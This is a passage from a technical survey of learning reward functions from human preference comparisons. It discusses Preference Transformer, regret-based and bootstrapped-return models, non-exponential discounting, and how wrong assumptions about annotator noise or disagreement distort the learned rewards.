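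These results show that a network can discover a missing record when one exists, but they don't show that people's judgements have this form. A program generated the labels from a known rule. Each label was the trajectory's numerical return, which contains much more information than a choice between two trajectories. Early and colleagues also limited the memory to two numbers because they knew two were enough, which someone learning from real people would not know. The method did tolerate some corrupted labels. With one exception, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the best network did as badly as the network without memory did on clean labels.

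### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, applied the idea to comparisons made by people. They keep the softmax but replace the plain sum in it with a weighted sum:

G = Σ wₜ r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ can depend on everything in the segment up to step *t*, and the weight wₜ can also depend on later steps. The weights let a few striking moments dominate the judgement, as in the peak-end rule. If every weight is 1 and every reward depends only on the current step, the formula reduces to the one Christiano and colleagues used.

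A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, computes these quantities in two stages. The first reads the states and actions in order and produces a summary at each step, using only that step and earlier ones. The second turns each summary into a reward and compares all the summaries with one another to set the weights, which sum to 1. Training adjusts both stages to minimise the cross-entropy of the recorded choices.

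The rewards can depend on the full history, so they can fit any return function on segments of fixed length even if all the weights are equal. For example, with weights of ½, rewards of 6 for a first visit to B and −4 for a second give Person 2's returns. So the weights don't extend what the model can represent, though they may make some patterns easier to learn.

Kim and colleagues tested the model on recorded behaviour from simulated robots. They answered the queries themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per dataset, and trained agents on the learned rewards. The baselines were a network without memory and an LSTM adapted from Early and colleagues. All three models learned from the same answers. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The maze and walking scores are normalised against an expert's, and the robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent.

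| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding a four-legged robot through mazes | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Walking and hopping | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Lifting and moving objects with a robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer did better than the network without memory on 10 of the 12 datasets. The LSTM can also represent judgements that depend on history, but it did worse than the network without memory on six. This extra flexibility is not enough by itself, and the architecture matters a good deal when there are only a few hundred answers.

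It is less clear how much of the gain comes from non-separable preferences. Kim and colleagues also trained the models on answers from a program that always preferred the segment with the larger sum of rewards, and Preference Transformer did well there too. They suggest that its rewards are easier for an agent to learn from, which would help even with additive returns. The baselines often did much worse with human answers than with the program's. This could be because people were not adding up rewards, but it could also be because people make mistakes and notice things that the program's reward ignored, such as which way a robot is facing.

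Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test, using 300 human answers to train a one-legged hopping robot to do two backflips in each jump. The recorded state doesn't include the number of turns so far, so a reward that depends only on the current step can't specify the task. An agent trained with Preference Transformer learned the double backflip, but one trained with the memoryless reward did not.

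The weights help predict people's choices, but the agent trains only on r̂ₜ, which is computed from a fixed number of recent steps. If someone judges a segment almost entirely by its ending, the earlier steps have weights near zero, so the comparisons provide little information about their rewards. But the agent still receives those rewards at full weight. r̂ₜ also cannot reflect any event that happened before the recent steps began, such as a plant being watered that morning. In the main experiments, the agent's policy depended only on the present state, so the same state could bring different rewards for reasons the agent could not observe.

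### Work since 2023

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2024 variant of these models, by Verma and Metcalf, that takes the weights from a transformer trained to predict what happens next in the environment. *VLP* (2025) uses video and a written instruction to give each trajectory a single preference score, so it does not need to split the score into steps.

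*RLAF* (2025) addresses goals in which events must happen in a certain order. An automaton, a simple machine that tracks which parts of the task are complete, compares the trajectories in place of a person. The paper proves that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores enough. The method is useful when someone can write down the rule, but the paper leaves open whether it could recover a rule that exists only in a person's judgement.

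*PrefMoE* (2026) keeps a transformer that reads whole sequences and adds several expert sub-networks, with a mechanism that sets how much weight each one gets. It argues that earlier models, however flexible over time, still assume that all the answers come from one consistent source. For large collections of crowdsourced answers, this assumption may matter as much as the assumption that a person's judgement is a sum of per-step rewards.

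Recent papers still use the additive model. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) and *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both collect reasons along with choices, but they compute a segment's value by combining rewards for single steps. A reason such as "the plant was already wet" would supply the fact that an additive model of Person 2 lacks, but the model could not use it unless the state recorded the earlier watering.

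### The cost of a more flexible return

Dropping the sum slows learning when the sum would have been right. Person 1's returns are 0, 1, 1 and 2. If all six pairs are compared equally often, a learner that fits one number to each trajectory needs about 3.2 times as many comparisons as an additive learner to measure the difference between AB and AA equally precisely. The additive learner needs fewer because it can estimate the same value from every comparison between trajectories with different numbers of visits. Its advantage grows quickly as trajectories get longer.

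The two learners also differ on trajectories that nobody has compared. Suppose the data cover AA, AB and BA but not BB. For Person 1, the additive learner correctly infers that BB is worth 2. For Person 2, it infers 6, but the true value is 1. A learner with a separate number for each trajectory has no estimate for BB in either case. An LSTM or a transformer will produce an estimate, but the comparisons do not determine it, so it may depend on the architecture and the random initial weights.

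An agent looks for the trajectory with the highest predicted return, so it tends to find trajectories that the model overrates. Random held-out comparisons may not reveal these errors, since they resemble the training data. A harder test is to hold out a whole kind of trajectory, such as all those with two visits to B, and see which model better predicts choices involving them.

If an agent does behave wrongly, new comparisons of its behaviour help a flexible learner more than an additive one. Once Person 2 has compared BB with AB often enough, a learner with one number per trajectory will lower its estimate for BB to 1 and leave AB at 3. The additive learner can only lower its value for every visit to B, including the first.

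## People who count regret, future value or discounted time

In reward learning, people usually compare segments of trajectories, and the standard model is that they compare them by partial return, the sum of the rewards in each segment. A learner that uses this model can misread people's choices even if their return over whole trajectories is a sum of rewards. Someone who watches two seconds of a robot's behaviour may also care about where the robot ends up or whether it acted sensibly. People may also discount delayed rewards differently from the model.

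### Partial return and regret

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of seven cells, numbered by their distance in steps from the door. It gets a reward of −1 at every time step, even if it stands still, and the task ends when it goes through the door. In one segment the robot walks from cell 5 to cell 3, and in another it walks from cell 5 to cell 7. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose each half the time, even though the first leaves the robot four steps closer to the door than the second.

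Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far it departs from the best possible behaviour. Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state *s*, and let Q*(s, a) again be the expected return of taking action *a* and acting optimally afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

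A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the person chooses by a softmax in which lower regret is better:

P(σ₁ over σ₂) = logistic(β(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁)))

If every action has a certain result, the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

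regret(σ) = V*(first state) − (partial return + V*(last state))

In the corridor, V* is minus the distance to the door. Walking towards the door has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and walking away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the person prefers the segment towards the door 98% of the time. The two models agree about complete trajectories with the same start, because no reward follows the end.

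When outcomes depend on chance, regret measures the quality of the decision rather than its outcome. The earlier coin-toss bet paid 4 or −6, for an expected return of −1, while declining it gave 0. Taking the bet has a regret of 1 whichever way the coin lands, so a person who judges by regret prefers declining the bet to taking it and winning 73% of the time. A person who judges by partial return prefers taking it and winning 98% of the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question. Their regret model assumes that people can recognise the best action, which is doubtful in tasks where they have little expertise.

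Regret also has a theoretical advantage. When people choose by partial return and make no errors, their choices reveal only how they rank winning, declining and losing. We can't tell from that ranking whether the bet is worth taking, but we can tell directly from choices made by regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret, with or without noise, are enough to identify the optimal policies.

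### The delivery van study

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed anyone who scored poorly on questions about the task or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

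| Model | Average cross-entropy on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| Every choice has probability one half | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

Both models used the true rewards, with only their scale fitted to the data. The regret model predicted people's choices better, but its loss still corresponds to a typical probability of only about 57% for the answer that people gave. Part of that loss was unavoidable, because people could also answer "same", and no model can have a loss below 0.69 on such an answer. In a more direct test, which held the difference in partial return fixed, the start and end states still affected people's choices. The rank correlation between those choices and the change in state value was at least 0.3.

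Knox and colleagues then hid the true rewards and had each model learn them from the choices. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret learner produced near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return learner. With about 180 or more, both always did, though the regret learner's average return was almost always slightly higher. The researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help the partial-return learner, which did worse than random driving without that batch. But the task also favored the regret learner, because it had large rewards at the end, where a model that accounts for what comes after the segment has the largest advantage.

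### Mistaking advantage for reward

Many systems have learned useful behaviour under the partial-return assumption, which is surprising if people really judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Negated regret is the sum of the advantages at each step. A partial-return learner looks for per-step numbers whose sums explain the choices, so it finds the advantages and treats them as rewards. The fit can be exact, so this mistake does not show up in the residuals.

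In a deterministic world, the advantage of moving from *s* to *s*′ is

A*(s, a) = R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

This is the true reward plus potential shaping, with the optimal value function as the potential. In the corridor, with γ = 1, it gives these numbers.

| Move | True reward | Reward the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the door | −1 | 0 |
| Standing still | −1 | −1 |
| One step away from the door | −1 | −2 |

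An agent with the inferred rewards still goes to the door, because the best action in every state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a negative reward. It doesn't need to plan, since the best action has the highest immediate reward. For the same reason, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. In simulations on 100 small grids, Knox and colleagues found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from inferred advantages than from the true reward.

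The mistake does more harm when the learner doesn't recover the advantages exactly. Adding the same constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so those comparisons can't determine the constant. If the learner adds 1.5 to every number in the table, standing still earns 0.5 a step, and the robot can collect reward forever by never leaving. A true reward learned with the same error would also have this problem. Knox and colleagues reduce it by extending segments past the end of the task with steps that earn nothing, so that the data include comparisons between finishing and carrying on.

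A robot that takes the action with the highest inferred number avoids the problem, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the actions. Across 1,080 simulated runs, this simpler method and ordinary planning gave different results in only 75. In 73 of those, the difference followed from whether the robot could gain reward by moving in a loop. However, the simpler method depends on people judging by regret. If they judge by partial return, the corridor's three moves all get −1, so the robot has no reason to prefer one, whereas a planner would still find the door.

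The inferred reward can also fail if the world changes. Suppose a second door opens at cell 7, so that reaching this cell also ends the task. From cell 5, the new door is two steps away and the old one is five. Under the true reward, the returns are −2 for the new door and −5 for the old one, so the robot should take the new door. Under the inferred reward, the returns are −4 and 0, so the robot walks to the old door. In the bet example, a learner that assumes partial return infers −1 for both winning and losing. An agent using those rewards will still decline the bet after the chance of winning rises to 90%, when the true expected return is 3.

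Knox and colleagues apply this reading to language models. Developers of chat systems typically learn a score for a single reply and train the model to maximise it one reply at a time. If the score is a reward, this amounts to ignoring the rest of the conversation by setting the discount factor to 0, and Knox and colleagues see no justification for that. If people judge by regret, the score is an advantage, and maximising it at each turn is correct. The training procedure is the same either way, so its success doesn't show which interpretation is right.

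### Adding the value of what comes next

Regret depends on what the person believes will happen next, and those beliefs can be false. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people instead judge a segment by its bootstrapped return:

partial return + V(last state)

Here *V* is the return the person expects after the segment ends, whether or not they are right. In a deterministic world, the formula differs from negated regret in two ways: *V* doesn't have to be the optimal value function, and the formula doesn't subtract the value of the starting state. If the person has correct beliefs and β = 1, two pairs of segments from the corridor are enough to tell the three models apart.

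| Pair | Log-odds under partial return | Under regret | Under bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step from cell 5 towards the door over a step from cell 5 away from it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Standing still in cell 1 over standing still in cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the second pair, both robots waste one step, so their regrets are equal. A person who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the robot that is nearer the door, even though it did nothing to get there. A partial-return learner would then infer that standing in cell 1 is rewarding in itself, and a robot trained on that reward may loiter there. Marklund and Van Roy note that the rewards learned by Christiano and colleagues seemed to include anticipated future rewards, which is what we would expect if people judge partly by what comes next.

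Now suppose the person wrongly believes pushing against the wall at cell 7 brings the robot out through the door. They then think cell 6 is two steps from the door and cell 4 is four. The bootstrapped return is −1 − 2 = −3 for a step from cell 5 to cell 6, and −1 − 4 = −5 for a step from cell 5 to cell 4. The person therefore prefers the step towards the wall 88% of the time.

A learner that fits *R* and *V* separately can still infer what this person wants. For example, the person can choose between a segment that steps from cell 5 to cell 6 and one that stands still in cell 5 before taking that step. Both segments end in cell 6, so *V* cancels, and log-odds of 1 in favour of the shorter segment mean that the extra time step has a reward of −1. The learner can then infer *V* from comparisons between segments that end in different cells. It concludes that the person wants the robot to leave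 quickly and has a false belief about the wall. A robot with a correct map can ignore *V* and use *R* to plan a route to the real door.

This works only if the starting states vary. If both segments in every pair start in the same cell, the learner can explain all the choices with *V* = 0 and rewards of 0 for a step from cell 5 to cell 6 and −2 for a step to cell 4. To rule out that explanation, the learner needs comparisons such as standing still in cell 7 against standing still in cell 4, which the explanation treats as equally good.

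Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of the result from two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over infinite futures. The second is that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and that they imagine every future with the same policy and the same rules for how the world works. Under these axioms, if *R* and *V* together fit the person's preferences over all segments, *R* ranks infinite futures correctly, even if the imagined rules are false.

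They also tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-cell grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one. The learner recovered nearly the same reward from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At four seconds per comparison, a person would need almost 17 hours. This test deliberately left out pairs of segments that ended in the same state, for which *V* cancels. The learner recovered the reward faster in a separate test where every segment ended in the same state.

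The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions about whether each learner, given unlimited data and a correct map of the world, recovers a reward that matches the person's goals.

| The person judges by | Partial-return learner | Regret learner | Bootstrapped-return learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct | If the person's beliefs are correct |
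| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return learner is the most robust of the three, since it includes partial return as the case where *V* is 0. But it doesn't help with a person who judges by regret and has false beliefs. Such a person sees nothing wrong with a robot that pushes against the wall in cell 7, so the learner gives that action a reward of 0. From cell 5, going to the wall and pushing forever has a return of 0, while walking to the real door has a return of −2, so the robot stays at the wall. This assumes that the person judges the push by what they think it should achieve. If they notice that the robot hasn't moved, they may give up the belief, a case Marklund and Van Roy leave for future work.

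### Discounting and short horizons

The usual form of discounting is exponential, with a constant factor γ. Many behavioural studies suggest that people instead discount hyperbolically, giving a reward after *t* steps a weight of 1/(1 + *kt*). This weight falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) illustrates the effect with a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. With *k* = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. Thirty days in advance, the two amounts count as $3.23 and $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but changes their mind when the day comes.

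Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example of how such reversals can affect an inferred reward. A person can buy a gym membership, for a reward of −1, or go home for 0. A member can then exercise, for −16, and enjoy the benefits one step later, for +30, or go home for 0. With *k* = 1, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home.

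Suppose the person chooses each action by a softmax with β = 1 and doesn't foresee the change of mind. They buy the membership 73% of the time, but members exercise only 27% of the time. A learner that assumes exponential discounting infers from the second choice that exercise and its benefits are together worth −1. This would make a membership useless, so the learner can explain the purchases only by giving buying itself a reward of +1. These rewards fit the choices exactly for any γ.

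A short planning horizon leads to a different error. Suppose another person has the same rewards but considers only the present step and the next, without discounting. Before buying, they see the price and the effort but not the benefits, so they value buying at −1 and do it 27% of the time. As a member, they see both the effort and the benefits, which are worth 14 together, and almost always exercise. A learner that assumes full planning with γ = 1 infers that membership gives access to something worth 14, so the reward for buying itself must be −15.

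| | True reward | Inferred from the hyperbolic discounter | Inferred from the short-sighted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | +1 | −15 |
| Exercise and its benefits together | 14 | −1 | 14 |

An agent acting for the first person would buy memberships and leave them unused, while an agent acting for the second would never buy one. Without discounting, buying a membership and using it is worth 13 to both people.

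Replacing the exponential model with the correct hyperbolic one isn't always enough. A hyperbolic discounter with rewards of +1 for buying, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits would make the same choices as the first person, so we can't tell from the data whether exercise is good for them. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that if a person doesn't discount exponentially, their behaviour usually doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

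Knowing from an outside source that membership costs 1 can help the learner. With the hyperbolic model, it can then work out the other rewards, −16 and 30, from the two choice probabilities. With the exponential model, it can at least detect an error, because exercise would have to be worth at least 2 to explain the purchases, but members' choices imply that it is worth −1.

Evans and colleagues try to infer people's discounting along with their preferences. They distinguish naive people, who don't foresee their changes of mind, from sophisticated people, who do and may take a longer route to avoid temptation. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model, which takes the routes into account, gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café. Three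 meals are weak evidence, and the result also depends on the prior for how much random error there is in the person's choices.

They also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. The participants rated highest the explanations in which the person gave in to temptation or avoided it. This shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, though people's explanations of one another can also be wrong. Even a correct explanation doesn't settle whether an assistant should serve the preference a person has in advance or the one they act on. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that an artificial adviser could usefully correct such inconsistencies, which would mean favoring the person's plan over their impulse.

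### Training people to fit the model

Researchers can also try to get people to choose as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery van task. They showed people each segment's partial return or regret, trained them to calculate one of the two, or only reworded the question. To encourage people to choose by partial return, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage people to choose by regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making". The control question was "Which path do you prefer?"

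| Intervention | Target model | People (intervention / control) | Significant shift towards the target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the same task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No |
| Training on the same task | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training on a different task | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
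| Training on a different task | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Rewording the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | No | Yes |

Showing the score is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward that the learner is trying to find. Training is more practical, but it has to carry over to tasks where nobody knows the reward. In the fifth and sixth rows, people trained with the van and then judged the route of a spaceship under different rules. Training in partial return carried over, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since people trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve the fit, because untrained people already chose largely by regret. The regret model fitted their choices better than the partial-return model fitted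 the choices of people trained in partial return.

Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In a version of the task with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", because they wanted people to consider both the rewards in the segment and the value of its last state. The wording did not significantly increase this, but it did move people significantly towards choosing by regret.

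The last column of the table is weaker evidence than the one before it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged whether the learned reward improved by comparing performance curves, without a statistical test, and most groups had only nine or ten people. In the sixth row, the learned reward improved even though the training had not measurably changed people's choices, so some of these improvements may be due to chance.

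One objection is that these interventions change the data instead of the model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the interventions change only how people express their reward, not the reward itself. That is plausible in their experiments, because they taught everyone the reward beforehand. Outside the laboratory, people have their own values, which may not be a sum over steps. Suppose someone trains Person 2, who wants exactly one watering, to add up a value for each watering. Person 2 might value each one at 3, which is right only for the first. Their answers would then fit the additive model perfectly, and the agent would water twice, which is worth only 1 to Person 2. The training would also have removed the residuals that could have revealed the mistake.

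However, no question is neutral, because even someone asked simply which path they prefer has to decide whether to judge the outcome or the decision, and people may choose differently. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people also change their answers when they think a system will learn from them. A more specific question at least makes clear what the answer is about, and a researcher can ask separately about the outcome and the decision. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, partial return shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

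## Wrong assumptions about noise and about the options considered

A learner can correctly model what people value in a trajectory and still misinterpret their choices. It must also assume how often people make mistakes, how the chance of a mistake depends on the stakes, whether everyone wants the same thing, and which options people considered. Some errors in these assumptions multiply every inferred return by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of trajectories and gambles unchanged. Others change the relative sizes of the returns, which may lead the agent to choose badly.

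### A constant error in β

A constant error in β only rescales the returns but, as with the robot's trip to the plant, the scale matters if the agent also faces a penalty. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the best policy under this penalty. It multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/w), where r is the response's reward and w is the penalty's weight, and then normalises. With a weight of 1, if one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by 2.7. If the learner assumes half the true β, it doubles the rewards, and the factor becomes 7.4. The model then moves further from its starting point than the developers intended.

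Adding a second kind of feedback can make a harmless error in β harmful. Suppose Person 2, who values AA at 0, AB and BA at 3, and BB at 1, compares BB with AA on a screen, with β = 1. They then choose between AB and AA by steering the robot with an awkward joystick, which lowers β to 0.25. The log-odds are 1 for BB over AA and 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for AB over AA. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both choices will infer a value of 1 for BB and 0.75 for AB, so the agent waters the plant twice even though Person 2 prefers AB. With either kind of feedback alone, the error would only have changed the scale of the inferred values.

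### Overestimating and underestimating β

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, because it makes the learner overconfident. For example, suppose a learner knows that the rewards of AB and BB differ by 2 but has no idea which is better. Person 2 answers in a hurry, with β = 0.5, and so picks AB, the better option, 73% of the time. In five comparisons, there is a 12% chance that they pick BB more often than AB. If they pick BB three times out of five, a learner with the correct β assigns a probability of 0.27 to AB being better. With β = 0.1 it would assign 0.45 and probably ask again, but with β = 5 it would assign 0.00005.

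A single suboptimal choice can have the same effect. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after such a choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If Person 2 once picks AA over AB, a learner with β = 1 gives that choice a probability of 0.047 under the true returns. With β = 5, the probability is about 3 in 10 million.

They also claim that if a person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. This is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax. If the true reward gap between two options is 1, a learner with β = 1 gives the correct choice a probability of 0.73. A gap of 2 would raise that probability to 0.88 and fit the choices better, so the learner ranks the options correctly but infers the wrong gap.

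Ghosal and colleagues tested the effect of β in simulated navigation on coloured grids, where the learner had to infer the value of each colour. The simulated person first gave feedback five times on each of four rewards that the learner already knew, and the learner fitted β to this feedback. It then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the person was very error-prone, the fitted β led to much better behaviour than the usual default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

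In further simulations, the person had a systematic bias, so no value of β was correct. Fitting β still helped when the person was short-sighted or paid attention mainly to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one with a correct model of the bias. With extreme short-sightedness, the softmax could reproduce the person's behaviour almost perfectly with many different rewards. The learner couldn't tell which was right, so a good fit is weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct.

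The user study had only seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, and the demonstrations were hard to give because the controls were slippery. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the default β made the demonstrations seem more informative than they were.

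Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low β when there is no good estimate. This is sensible when a learner has five answers and a fixed range of possible rewards. With unlimited data and a separate penalty, however, a low β inflates the inferred returns, and the agent may accept penalties that the person would not. Fitting β avoids setting it too high or too low, but doing so requires people to act on a reward that someone has given them, and they may be more or less careful about their own goals.

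### Careless answers

Suppose half the annotators choose at random and the other half have β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 for everyone will underestimate large differences in reward more than small ones. The annotators with β = 1 choose a gain of 4 over no gain with probability 0.982, but the probability in the pooled data is 0.741, from which the learner infers a gain of only 1.05. For a true gain of 1, it infers 0.47. The inferred gain cannot exceed 1.10, however large the true gain is, because the random annotators choose the option with no gain in a quarter of all comparisons.

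The agent may then choose a certain gain of 1 over a 30% chance of the larger gain, even though the gamble is worth 1.2. The table shows what the agent would choose if people had compared each gain only with nothing.

| Share of annotators who answer at random | Inferred value of the gain of 4 | Inferred value of the gain of 1 | Inferred value of the 30% chance | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
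| 0% | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 | The gamble |
| 1% | 3.76 | 0.99 | 1.13 | The gamble |
| 10% | 2.65 | 0.89 | 0.79 | The certain gain |
| 50% | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.32 | The certain gain |

No single β would fix this, because assuming a lower β would enlarge both values without changing their ratio. Having annotators compare the two gains directly helps somewhat. If half the annotators are careless and all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting values are 1.20 and 0.36, which make the gamble and the certain gain about equally good.

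A better remedy is to include random answers in the model, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. The learner then has to know the share of random answers or estimate it from pairs where the better option is obvious.

### Noise with a different shape

The softmax corresponds to Gumbel noise on each option, but the noise could also be normally distributed. For example, if three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 2, and the noise in each comparison is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the person prefers the second trajectory to the first with probability 0.841, and the third to the second equally often. Both probabilities have log-odds of 1.67, so under the softmax the log-odds for the third over the first would be 3.34. But the person makes that choice with probability 0.977, which has log-odds of 3.76, so no return function makes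 the softmax fit all three pairs.

The practical error here is small. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit correctly spaces the trajectories evenly, and only the scale of the spacing, 1.73, is wrong. The fit predicts probabilities of 0.849 and 0.969, each within a percentage point of the truth.

The distortion is greater when one choice is nearly certain. With the same normal noise, a person fails to pick a gain of 4 over nothing only 3 times in 100,000, so the log-odds of picking it are 10.4. For a gain of 1, they are 1.67. The learner therefore infers that the larger gain is worth 6.2 times as much as the smaller one, when it is worth four times as much. An agent with these values would give up a certain gain of 1 for a 20% chance of 4, which is worth only 0.8. Normal noise makes the agent too willing to gamble on large gains, the opposite of the effect of random answers.

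### When the proportions survive

A learner that assumes the wrong noise curve can sometimes still recover the reward weights in the right proportions. Suppose the return is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes of travel and number of turns, with true weights *w*. Let *x* be the list of feature differences in a comparison, and suppose the person's choice probability depends only on the difference in return, *t* = *w*·*x*. The learner will recover *w* up to a common factor if, among comparisons with the same *t*, the average difference in every feature is proportional to *t*. This is true, for example, if the feature differences are normally distributed around zero.

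The argument takes three steps.

1. Take any other weights *b*. Among comparisons with the same *t*, their predictions *b*·*x* vary, but the average prediction is *ct* for some constant *c*.
2. The person's choice probability is the same in all these comparisons, and the cross-entropy loss is convex in the prediction. Replacing the varying predictions with their average therefore can't increase the average loss.
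3. The weights *cw* predict exactly *ct*, so they fit at least as well as *b*.

The economist Paul Ruud published conditions of this kind in 1983 for models of discrete choice, and the statisticians Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan generalised the result in 1989. *Posterior accuracy and calibration under misspecification in Bayesian generalized linear models* (2023) says the practical value of their result is unclear, because nobody knows the constant. This matters less in reward learning, because an agent that only ranks trajectories and gambles doesn't need the constant. *On generalized multinomial models and joint percentile estimation* (2012) adds that the intercept, unlike the weights, is not identified at all if the noise curve is unknown. In a comparison, the intercept would represent a tendency to favour whichever option comes first.

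The condition fails for the careless annotators if the gains of 4 and 1 are the weights of two features and every comparison varies only one feature. Comparisons with *t* = 4 then involve only the first feature and those with *t* = 1 only the second, and the learner infers weights of 1.05 and 0.47, a ratio of 2.2 instead of 4. If the feature differences were normally distributed, the learner would still infer a ratio of 4 from the same annotators. The choice of questions therefore matters even when the return is a weighted sum, and a learner that selects its own questions may easily break the condition. The result also doesn't apply if people are more careless about some features than others, because the choice probability then depends on more than *t*.

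### People who want different things

Annotators may also disagree because they have different values. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, or the instructions they received. Normal noise is a special case of hidden context, where the context is the momentary error in how a person judges each option.

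One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. To add some numbers, suppose that 80% of users gain 1 if the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20% gain 10 if it mentions the grant. Mentioning it is better on average, with a mean gain of 2 rather than 0.8. But if everyone chooses what is best for them, 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. The learner then infers that leaving it out is better by log 4 = 1.39, because it counts each comparison the same, however much is at stake for the person who makes it.

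Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, the learner ranks them by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The proof assumes that all pairs are equally common and that the learner can give each option any value. The resulting ranking can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Y's average probability of beating the others is 70% and X's is 60%, so the learner ranks Y above X even though most annotators prefer X.

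| Answer | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

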